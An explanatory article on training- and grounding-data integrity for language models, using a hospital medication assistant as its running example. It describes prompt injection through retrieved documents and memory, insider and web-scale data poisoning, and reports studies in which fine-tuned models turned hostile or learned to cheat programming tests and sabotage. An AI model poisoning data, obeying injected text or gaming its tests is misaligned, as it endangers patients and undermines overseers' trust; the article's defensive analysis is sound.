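# Integrity of training and grounding data in language-model systems: labels, privileges and protection against misrepresentation

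## What does data integrity mean in a language-model system?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a token). Its output depends on two kinds of data. Training data are the texts and labels that a developer uses to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to make each prediction. Grounding data are the texts that the model receives with a question after training, such as search results, documents, the output of other programs and notes from earlier conversations. Data integrity is the degree to which these data are unaltered, come from their stated source and are correctly described. When integrity fails, a model can give a wrong answer even if its code has no faults.

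Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose model to use as a medication assistant. The model checks each new prescription against the patient's notes and the hospital's drug guidelines, and a pharmacist reads the result. Researchers are already testing such systems. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, divided 40 invented patient cases, containing 91 prescribing errors, among six pharmacists. The pharmacists' accuracy was 46% alone and 61% with a model's help, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a trial of models that run on local machines.

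### The path from web page to prescription

Pretraining comes first. The model works through an enormous body of text, usually from web crawls, books and articles, and its weights shift until it predicts the next token well, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains in an appendix. Anyone who can put text where a crawler will collect it can write to this stage. A joint information sheet, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), points to two less obvious writers: a person who buys an expired web address to which a published dataset still links, and a person who edits Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots. (The US National Security Agency wrote the sheet with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.)

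The hospital can hardly check any of this. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists what developers have disclosed about some well-known models. For GPT-4, OpenAI named only "licensed, created, and publicly-available data sources", and for Llama 2, Meta gave a total of two trillion tokens with no breakdown by source.

Next the developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes training on example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the same three phases.

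Fine-tuning on example answers uses pairs of a prompt and a good response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token. For the assistant, a pair might be a prescription for a patient with failing kidneys and a pharmacist's note reducing the dose. The vendor's staff and contractors write such pairs, and hospital employees do so unintentionally when their ordinary records later become training examples. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, record-keeping personnel, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who could insert altered data during their normal duties, without access to the training code.

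In preference training, people rank several answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. In both methods, raters supply the preference labels. If the vendor also collects feedback from customers, every clinician with a rating button can add a few. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an insider uses that route to bias medication recommendations.

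In the last phase, reinforcement learning with automatic graders, the reward model is replaced by a fixed rule, such as comparing the model's final number with an answer key. The training set in *OLMo-Detect* combines two collections of mathematics problems with prompts for which a program can check whether the model followed the instructions. For a medication assistant, dose calculations would suit this method. People still write the problems, the answer key and the checking program, though they don't rate individual answers. If the key has a misplaced decimal, the grader will reward the wrong dose every time the problem comes up.

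After training, the model's weights stay fixed, and new information is supplied with the question, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the hospital's documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. Ong and colleagues split each drug monograph (a reference article on one medicine) into four parts, covering adverse reactions, mechanism, interactions and dosing, and retrieved 50 passages at a time. The retrieved text can come from the publishers of the monographs, the pharmacists who maintain the local guidelines, or anyone else with permission to save a file in a folder that the indexing software scans. The search ranks passages by subject and ignores who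 wrote them, so a stray file about the right drug can rank as high as the official one.

The assistant may also call tools: the laboratory system, an interaction database, a web search, the inbox that holds letters from other hospitals. Their outputs enter the same prompt, so outside doctors, website owners and patients who send messages can also write text that the model reads. An attacker can do this without an account at the hospital. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe an attacker who can only control a webpage, PDF or email that an application may later retrieve.

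Stored memory is unusual because the model itself writes it. If an assistant reads in a forwarded email that a patient tolerates penicillin and saves a note saying so, the sender of the email has in effect written to the memory. The note will then appear in later sessions without the email attached.

### Integrity, confidentiality and truth

NSA takes its definition of integrity from a US intelligence community lexicon. Integrity is the "degree to which data can be trusted" based on its provenance, pedigree and lineage, and on its conformance with the rules for how it relates to other data. For data in transit, the definition narrows to whether one can verify that no person or program changed the data unexpectedly.

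Older computer-security usage is narrower. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses "data integrity" to mean only that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data by accident or without authority. It calls confidence in the source "source integrity" and the accuracy of the underlying information "correctness integrity". The broader definition suits language models better, since a model can make mistakes with an unaltered file that has the wrong name on it. But it is still worth treating accuracy separately, as Shirey does.

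Data can have integrity and still be false. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a drug monograph with a misprint in the maximum dose, and a hospital downloads it, confirms the manufacturer's digital signature and stores it unchanged. The file has integrity because it is unaltered and correctly attributed, but the dose is wrong. A ward clerk who corrected the misprint without permission would make the file accurate at the expense of its integrity. NSA repeats a similar warning that content credentials, the signed records of origin that creators can attach to a file, do not by themselves establish that the content is true.

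Whether information is correct can also depend on where it is used, so an authentic guideline from one country can be bad advice in another. In the trial by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists did worse with the model's help on one type of error, inappropriate dosing regimens, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers point out that dosing practice varies between regions and institutions, and that the model's developer had not restricted its training data to curated or current dosing guidance.

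Confidentiality is also different from integrity. Data are confidential if they reach only those authorized to know them. A leaked list of patients and their prescriptions may still be completely accurate, and someone can alter a dosing table without leaking it.

### Labels and privileges

The word "label" has three meanings in this field, and all three can apply to a single document, such as a letter from another hospital listing a patient's medicines. A sensitivity label records who may see the letter, perhaps only the treating team. A trust label records which channel the letter came through and how far the hospital trusts that channel, such as "outside correspondence, unverified". If the letter later becomes a training or test example, a pharmacist may add an annotation label giving the answer the model should produce, such as "contains a duplicate prescription". The annotation can be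 wrong even when the other two labels are right. Even a correct trust label does not show whether the list matches what the patient takes.

A privilege is permission to read, change or cause something. Both people and programs hold privileges. A senior pharmacist may edit the dosing table, while a nurse may only read it. The assistant's account might be allowed to open patient records and draft an order but not to sign one. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

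Text can also have privilege, meaning authority over what the model does. The hospital's standing instructions are supposed to direct the assistant, while a retrieved monograph is supposed only to inform it. Prompt injection occurs when the model carries out a command in text that was never granted that authority, such as a sentence in the monograph. Ordinary software can refuse a nurse's attempt to edit the dosing table, but a language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of tokens and distinguishes their authority only to the extent that it has been trained to.

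### Why writing matters more than reading

A lecture for Purdue's *Access Control* course notes that a person must read a secret to leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Protecting confidentiality therefore begins with controlling who may read data, while protecting integrity begins with controlling who may write it.

Two models from the 1970s turn this into rules. The Bell-LaPadula model protects confidentiality. Under it, a person or program may not read data above its own secrecy level, and may not write to a lower level, since that could leak secrets. The Biba model protects integrity. Under it, a person or program may not write to data above its own integrity level, and may not read data from a lower level, since it could then pass bad data upward.

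MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, introduced the Biba rules and gave a short proof that they work. A program *s* may read a file *a* only if *L(s)* ≤ *L(a)*, where *L* is the integrity level, and may write to a file *b* only if *L(b)* ≤ *L(s)*. So if data pass from *a* through *s* to *b*, then *L(b)* ≤ *L(a)*. The same inequality holds at every further step, so data never end up in a file more trusted than the one they started in, however many programs handle them. How much protection this gives depends on how well people assign the levels at the outset.

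Secrecy and integrity need separate sets of levels. MITRE gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes, which is useful to many ordinary programs and vital to military logistics in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it. The same is true of a hospital's dosing table, which contains nothing secret but could kill someone if edited without authorization.

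Applied strictly, the Biba rules would severely limit a medication assistant, because a program trusted to change orders could never open an email from a patient. MITRE also describes a looser variant, the low-water mark policy, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted item it has read. The assistant could then open the email, but would afterwards lose permission to change orders. MITRE found the behaviour of this policy "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose access to files it needs and only a restart restores its original level. Information-flow control, in which software outside the model carries labels along with the data and limits what they may influence, involves the same trade-off between safety and usefulness.

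### Error, planted falsehood and misrepresentation

The assistant's data can be wrong without anyone intending harm. A pharmacist preparing example answers might mistakenly mark a full dose as correct for a patient whose kidneys can clear only half of it. The model would then train on that wrong annotation label as it would on any other. Ong and colleagues guarded against such mistakes in their answer key by having at least one pharmacist and one physician grade every case and a third expert settle disagreements.

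Some false data are planted deliberately. For example, someone might publish web pages claiming that two drugs are safe together when they are not, and a crawler might collect those pages for pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the unaltered dataset.

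Data are misrepresented when they are presented as something they are not. For example, a hospital's document store might list a drug company's sales leaflet as the work of the hospital's pharmacy committee, or a protocol withdrawn three years ago might carry this year's date. Every statement in the leaflet may be accurate, but the assistant and the pharmacist reading its answer give it more weight than they would if they knew its source. An attacker can also plant a false statement and attribute it to a trusted source. Detecting both the falsehood and the false attribution requires checking facts and origin, because each check detects only one of them.

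The remedy depends on where the data ended up, whatever the motive behind them. The leaflet is in the document store, so the hospital can delete it or correct its heading, and the next search will return something else. If the hospital deletes the leaflet, it has to delete every copy. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, split 1,343 drug monographs into 8,759 indexed segments, an average of six or seven per monograph. Any segment left in the index would remain available to the model, as would any note the assistant had saved to memory after reading the document.

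The model has already trained on the mistaken kidney dose and the false claim about the two drugs, so removing the source file from the training set does not change its weights. To fix the dose, the developer can return to a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning, correct the label and repeat fine-tuning. Removing the false claim, which came from web pages, may require repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. NSA mentions a cheaper defence, adding enough sound data to outnumber the bad, but notes that it works only during training. A hospital that bought its model needs the vendor to do any of this.

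Retrieving a correct document may not correct an error that a model learned in training. Ong and colleagues compared five models and found that retrieval raised accuracy for four of them, but the best model scored 51% without the hospital's documents and 49% with them. The researchers used the version without retrieval in their trial with pharmacists. One explanation they offer is that retrieved text may not fully override what a model learned in training when the two conflict.

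## What do wrong labels do to a model, and how well do label checks find them?

Correct documents do not reliably override what a model learned in training, so wrong annotation labels matter even to a hospital with well-maintained guidelines. Training on a wrong label rewards the model for a wrong answer. A wrong label in a test set marks a correct answer as wrong, or marks a wrong answer as correct when the model makes the same mistake as the annotator.

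### How labels go wrong

Some examples have no single right answer. Two pharmacists may reasonably prefer different doses for the same patient, but a preference dataset records one dose as the winner. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, read suspicious items from seven public benchmarks and found duplicate options, answers that depend on a convention, and pairs of responses that were about equally good. They think such items may still be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but a test treats every label as correct.

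More often, the rule that produced the label was at fault. One benchmark pairs a very short response with a detailed one that contains a deliberately inserted error, and labels the short one as better. But the short response may leave out so much that the flawed one is still more useful. Other errors came from older datasets and were copied into new benchmarks along with the questions.

Annotators make more errors when they rush, especially if they are paid per item, and chatbots make rushing easy. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers hired for a summarizing task had used a language model. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but annotators who consult the same one will still tend to make the same mistakes.

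Developers sometimes use a model to write a test's answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of a medical calculation test. In one item, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a value that no living patient could have. In another, the scoring code counted one component of a coma scale twice. A third item asked for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The right response was to decline to answer. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed.

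An automatic grader can also be wrong when the answer key is right. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give the example of a grader that compares strings. It may reject the answer 1/e² − 1/6 because the key has the same number written as (6 − e²)/6e².

### How common wrong labels are

Northcutt and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in ten popular test sets, asked people to check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models on those benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues re-annotated part of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated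 that 6.49% of the exam's questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

Recent audits have found even more errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. One author proposed corrections, a second verified them, and a third settled disputes. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports a substantial amount of wrong or inconsistent reference data in every public benchmark it reviewed for extracting information into a fixed format.

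Tests reviewed by experts can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had independently reviewed each one. A model passes a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review of the 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected correct solutions. For example, one test imported a function by a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

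Those percentages apply to problems that models often failed, where bad tests are likely to be more common. Even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be defective. Epoch AI, a research group, now tags the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and every error counted against it is a labeling error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that on image benchmarks, 42–48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images whose labels an audit had flagged. A wrong key can also reward a model for having seen the key. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release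 notes.

### Wrong preferences

Researchers usually measure the effect of wrong preference labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of a dataset's pairs and training on the result. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports this experiment for direct preference optimization (DPO) on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The trained model won 84.5% of comparisons with no swaps, 81.8% with 20% of pairs swapped and 79.6% with 40% swapped. On a second dataset, swapping 40% of pairs reduced the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5%.

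These losses are small, given that 40% of the added labels were wrong. Random swaps partly cancel out, because four correct pairs on a subject outweigh one swapped pair. Later audits showed that the "unswapped" Anthropic data already contained wrong labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, tried to cancel the remaining effect mathematically. The ordinary DPO loss for a pair is L = −log σ(βh). Here h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the model favours the chosen answer. Suppose that each recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with probability e, where e is less than one half. The corrected loss is

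L̂ = [(1 − e) · L(recorded order) − e · L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2e).

Let A be the ordinary loss on the true order and B the loss on the reverse order. With probability 1 − e the record is right and the numerator is (1 − e)A − eB. With probability e the record is wrong and the numerator is (1 − e)B − eA. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities cancels the B terms and leaves [(1 − e)² − e²]A, which equals (1 − 2e)A. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives A, the loss that clean data would have given.

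Suppose e is 0.2 and the model gives the truly better answer a 75% chance of winning, so that A is 0.288 and B is 1.386. The corrected loss is −0.079 on a correctly recorded pair and 1.752 on a swapped one. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.288, the same as A.

The correction requires more data as the flip rate rises. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of models, that the trained model's error is at most of the order of √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs and e the flip rate. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%.

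The derivation assumes that every pair has the same chance of being wrong. If a particular pair has flip rate q and the developer assumes e, the numerator averages (1 − q − e)A + (q − e)B, and the B terms cancel only if q equals e. Suppose raters label every pair correctly except those about kidney patients, where they always prefer the confident answer with the full dose. If such pairs make up 10% of the data, the overall flip rate is 10%, but q is 1 for kidney patients and 0 for everyone else. With e set to 0.1, the loss on the kidney pairs is (0.9B − 0.1A)/0.8, which still trains the model towards the full dose. The recorded preferences would look the same if the full dose really were better.

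Even with random swaps, the correction has not always helped. Chowdhury and colleagues reported gains over ordinary DPO, but in the comparison on Anthropic's data, the score with their loss fell from 84.4% to 79.7%, almost exactly as it did with the uncorrected loss. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tested a different robust method. By reward-model scores, most versions of that method beat the baselines on clean labels, fell slightly behind when 30% of labels were swapped, and led again at 60%.

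*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair gets no weight if its estimated probability is one half. If the estimate is higher, training can reverse the recorded preference. This fits the kidney example better, provided that something other than the raters' votes shows which pairs to distrust.

### Wrong rewards

Researchers disagree more sharply about reinforcement learning with automatic graders. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems with deliberately corrupted grades. For each group of answers the model produced to a problem, they inverted the whole group's test results with probability p. Up to p = 20%, the average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the score after clean training. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and from 40% it fell substantially.

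They explain that the training method compares answers within a group and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Inverting a group's grades exactly reverses its update, so if a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average update is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 20%, the model still moves in the right direction, but the average update is 60% as large. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) separates the rate of rejecting right answers from the rate of accepting wrong ones. Right answers then score higher than wrong ones on average only if the two rates add up to less than 1.

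Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested errors that are harder to overcome by replacing correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the key corrupted as with a clean key. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even at 70%, whereas Llama models got worse at 50%. Qwen models also got worse at 50% on graph problems, which were probably rare in their pretraining data. The Llama models learned the wrong mathematical answers about as fast as the right ones.

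Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong answers reduces a model's accuracy. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. When Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 20 of those "wrong" answers, eight were right, often because a problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one. After they removed 16.4% of the dataset for this reason and retrained, accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 8.5–10% lower than with clean data, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for using the right answer format. With 10% wrong answers the loss was 1.5%, and they found no safe proportion of wrong answers.

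They also trained five models on the 600 BIRD examples before and after correction. Accuracy was 5.7–12.1% lower with the original labels than with the corrected ones. This result is closest to ordinary practice because people made the errors during real annotation work.

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem graded wrongly once would probably be graded correctly later, whereas a misprinted answer key is wrong every time. Plesner and colleagues' 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, which is too wide to rule out a loss like the one Zhu and Kang measured. They also tested more realistic errors by having another model predict whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a large grading model and 0.704 with a small one, compared with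 0.900 with real tests. Rahman and colleagues generated wrong answers in much the same way as the earlier researchers, so some of those answers may also have been right.

A model also easily learns wrong answers that it already tends to give. Zhu and Kang's model received 149% more reward on the wrong answer key than on the clean one, because the wrong key contained answers from a copy of the same model. The model explored fewer alternatives, and its responses became shorter.

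Correction formulas have done little for such errors. Zhu and Kang gave one method the true noise rate, which no developer would know, and it still did not reliably beat ordinary training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that older methods estimate how often one fixed category is mislabeled as another, and open-ended answers have no fixed categories. Rahman and colleagues had more success preparing the model first. They continued pretraining a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions, after which it could improve even with 70% of the answer key corrupted.

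A few random errors in a large set of dose calculations would probably do the hospital little harm. A misprint in the reference table staff used to compute all the kidney doses would be worse, even if it affected the same number of examples.

### Narrow errors that spread

The experiments so far measured how well a model does the task it trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that wrong examples can also change behaviour elsewhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

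In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The harmful answers almost disappeared, so the change depended on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone, not on the code alone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding to bad advice. They fine-tuned models on wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and the models' behaviour became worse in general. When they mixed wrong and right answers in different proportions, broad misalignment appeared once the wrong share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

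If a few per cent of a hospital's examples contain honest mistakes, that share is well below that range. The share may not be so low when a vendor fine-tunes on one narrow collection of bad records, and tests of prescribing accuracy alone would not reveal a change in the model's general behaviour.

Inoculation prompting builds on the security-class result. The developer keeps the bad examples but adds a training instruction that truthfully describes them, such as one saying that the assistant writes insecure code. The instruction is removed after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this greatly reduced emergent misalignment. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

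In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in reinforcement learning. Their model learned to cheat on programming tests and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, although the model cheated as much as before.

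Inoculation therefore limits how far the effects of a bad label spread, but it doesn't correct the error. A model trained on wrong kidney doses with a truthful warning may still give them. The method also requires the developer to know which examples are bad, which depends on how well the label checks find them.

### Checks by people

The simplest check is to have several people label the same example. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10% of examples, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes because they rely on the same misleading guideline or the same chatbot, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single annotator.

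Agreement statistics show how consistent annotators are. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, subtracts the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two pharmacists each call 80% of prescriptions safe, and they agree on 90 out of 100. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction to larger groups. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own knowledge, five people independently labelled 600 items. They agreed unanimously on 85.5%, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.851. Agreement this high shows that the instructions were clear enough for people to apply them consistently, but not that the instructions were correct.

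Hidden test items measure accuracy more directly. The organizer mixes examples with known answers into the work and drops annotators who miss too many. Someone who mislabels 20% of examples has an 11% chance of getting all ten hidden items right. But an annotator who deliberately mislabels a single drug will pass unless a hidden item concerns that drug. The check also removes careful annotators if the organizer's own answers are wrong.

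Expert adjudication can catch errors that everyone else shares, since an expert can consult a source outside the dataset. But it is expensive, and experts can miss flaws in a task that become visible only after strong models have tried it. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's first reviewers approved tests that looked reasonable, while later reviewers had failed solutions to guide them.

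### Confident learning by hand

Confident learning, the algorithm Northcutt and colleagues used, flags labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict label probabilities for the part left out. The developer repeats this until every example has a prediction. Here are ten invented prescriptions, six labelled safe and four labelled unsafe.

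| Prescription | Given label | Probability safe | Probability unsafe | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | safe |
| B | safe | 0.90 | 0.10 | safe |
| C | safe | 0.85 | 0.15 | safe |
| D | safe | 0.60 | 0.40 | neither |
| E | safe | 0.35 | 0.65 | neither |
| F | safe | 0.25 | 0.75 | **unsafe** |
| G | unsafe | 0.10 | 0.90 | unsafe |
| H | unsafe | 0.15 | 0.85 | unsafe |
| I | unsafe | 0.25 | 0.75 | unsafe |
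| J | unsafe | 0.70 | 0.30 | **safe** |

Each class gets its own threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the examples carrying its label. For "safe" this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.25)/6 = 0.65. For "unsafe" it is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.30)/4 = 0.70. An example counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. (If it reaches both, it counts towards the likelier one.)

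F is labelled "safe" but counts as unsafe, and J is labelled "unsafe" but counts as safe, so a person should look at both. E is not flagged because the classifier gives it a 0.65 probability of being unsafe, which is below the threshold of 0.70. Flagging every disagreement between label and classifier would have included E. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is generally more confident about one class than the other.

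The counts also give an estimate of the error rate. Of the six prescriptions labelled safe, three count as safe and one as unsafe. Scaling these counts to total six gives 4.5 and 1.5. Of the four labelled unsafe, one counts as safe and three as unsafe, so these counts need no scaling. The estimate is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 wrong labels in ten, although only two specific prescriptions have been identified as mislabelled.

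In Northcutt and colleagues' ten test sets, people confirmed about half of the flagged labels as wrong. They did not check the unflagged examples in the same way, so the 3.3% error rate is a lower bound and the study gives no figure for recall, the share of all wrong labels that a check finds.

The method misses consistent errors. If every full dose for a kidney patient is labelled "safe" in the training data, the classifier learns to predict "safe" with high confidence, and the method flags nothing. Worse, if one pharmacist labelled a few of these doses correctly, the method may flag those correct labels as errors. It also misses an attack that mislabels a whole narrow category rather than scattered examples.

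### Checks by models

An auditor can also look for wrong labels without training a classifier, by finding questions on which many existing models disagree with the official answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity tests when at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. Further checking confirmed that the official answer was wrong for 238 of the flagged questions (23.8%). For another 653, the official answer was right and the models shared a misconception.

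Land and Bikel did much better by considering which models disagreed. They gathered the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items and used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on ability, c is the success rate of very weak models and d that of arbitrarily strong ones. For each item they fitted the curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. On a hard but sound question, stronger models match the key more often, and d = 1 fits better. If stronger models match it less often, d = 0 fits better and the key is suspect.

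Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. Among all 874 flagged items, 81% were either wrong or too subjective to have one answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. There were about twenty times as many unflagged items, so these figures imply that the method found only a little over half of the bad items. Simply counting how many models disagreed gave 73.5% precision in the top 200.

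These figures may overstate how well the method works, because Land and Bikel took their reference verdicts mostly from other strong models, and a misconception those models share would count as a correct answer. The method also cannot check items on which every model gives the same answer, and Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 of these. Contamination can also hide errors. One reward model agreed with the suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had trained on data that overlapped with the tests.

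When a model makes the final judgment, the number of label errors found can depend on which model is used. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit in which an automatic score flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of these as errors. At least two of three judges from different companies agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a human preference wrong. The flagged pairs were mislabeled only about 1.7 times as often as random ones.

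Running one judge model repeatedly is a poor substitute for using several. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested seven open models on 250 items and found that each model's repeated verdicts on an item were strongly correlated. Ten identical verdicts from one model may therefore provide little more evidence than a single verdict. Judge models from different developers are more independent, but they may have been pretrained on the same incorrect source.

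### Separating annotators from reviewers

Who performs a check matters as well as how. China's national standard *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, covers both and lists data poisoning among the threats it addresses. In any one task, the person who labels the data should not also review them. An arbitrator decides disputed labels, and a supervisor spot-checks the work of the others. For manual checks, the organizer must randomly choose annotators who did not work on the batch to examine a random sample of it. The record of each correction must include both versions of the label, who made each one and when.

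The rules are stricter for "safety" data, which teach a model how to respond to risky requests. Every item needs approval from at least one reviewer, and if more than 5% fail, the organizer must discard the batch. For ordinary data, someone must sample every batch by hand and send inaccurate items back for relabelling.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a translation of the 2024 draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task, which is stricter than the final text, where only labelling and reviewing must be separate. CSET notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Because the check compares labels with the annotation rules, a reviewer can enforce those rules faithfully and still approve a false or one-sided answer.

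Separate reviewers make it harder for one dishonest employee to approve their own work, but not for two who cooperate. The standard also sets no sample size, and a small sample can miss rare errors. Zhu and Kang found no errors in a sample of 100 verdicts from their automatic judge, but the true error rate could still have been as high as 3% at 95% confidence. If a batch of 10,000 prescriptions contains 30 deliberately mislabelled kidney doses, a random sample of 300 has about a 40% chance of missing them all. If the hospital knows that kidney dosing is dangerous, it can instead have a specialist check every such prescription against the drug's monograph.

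## How much planted text does it take to change a trained model?

The 30 mislabelled kidney doses in that batch of 10,000 are 0.3% of it. Whether so few could change a model depends on how training responds to a small amount of deliberately false data mixed with sound data. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing data so that a model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, often 0.1%, though Alber and colleagues' medical attack needed only 0.001%. The same share of a larger dataset is more text, and 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is 260 million, more than an attacker could realistically plant. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset gives no protection.

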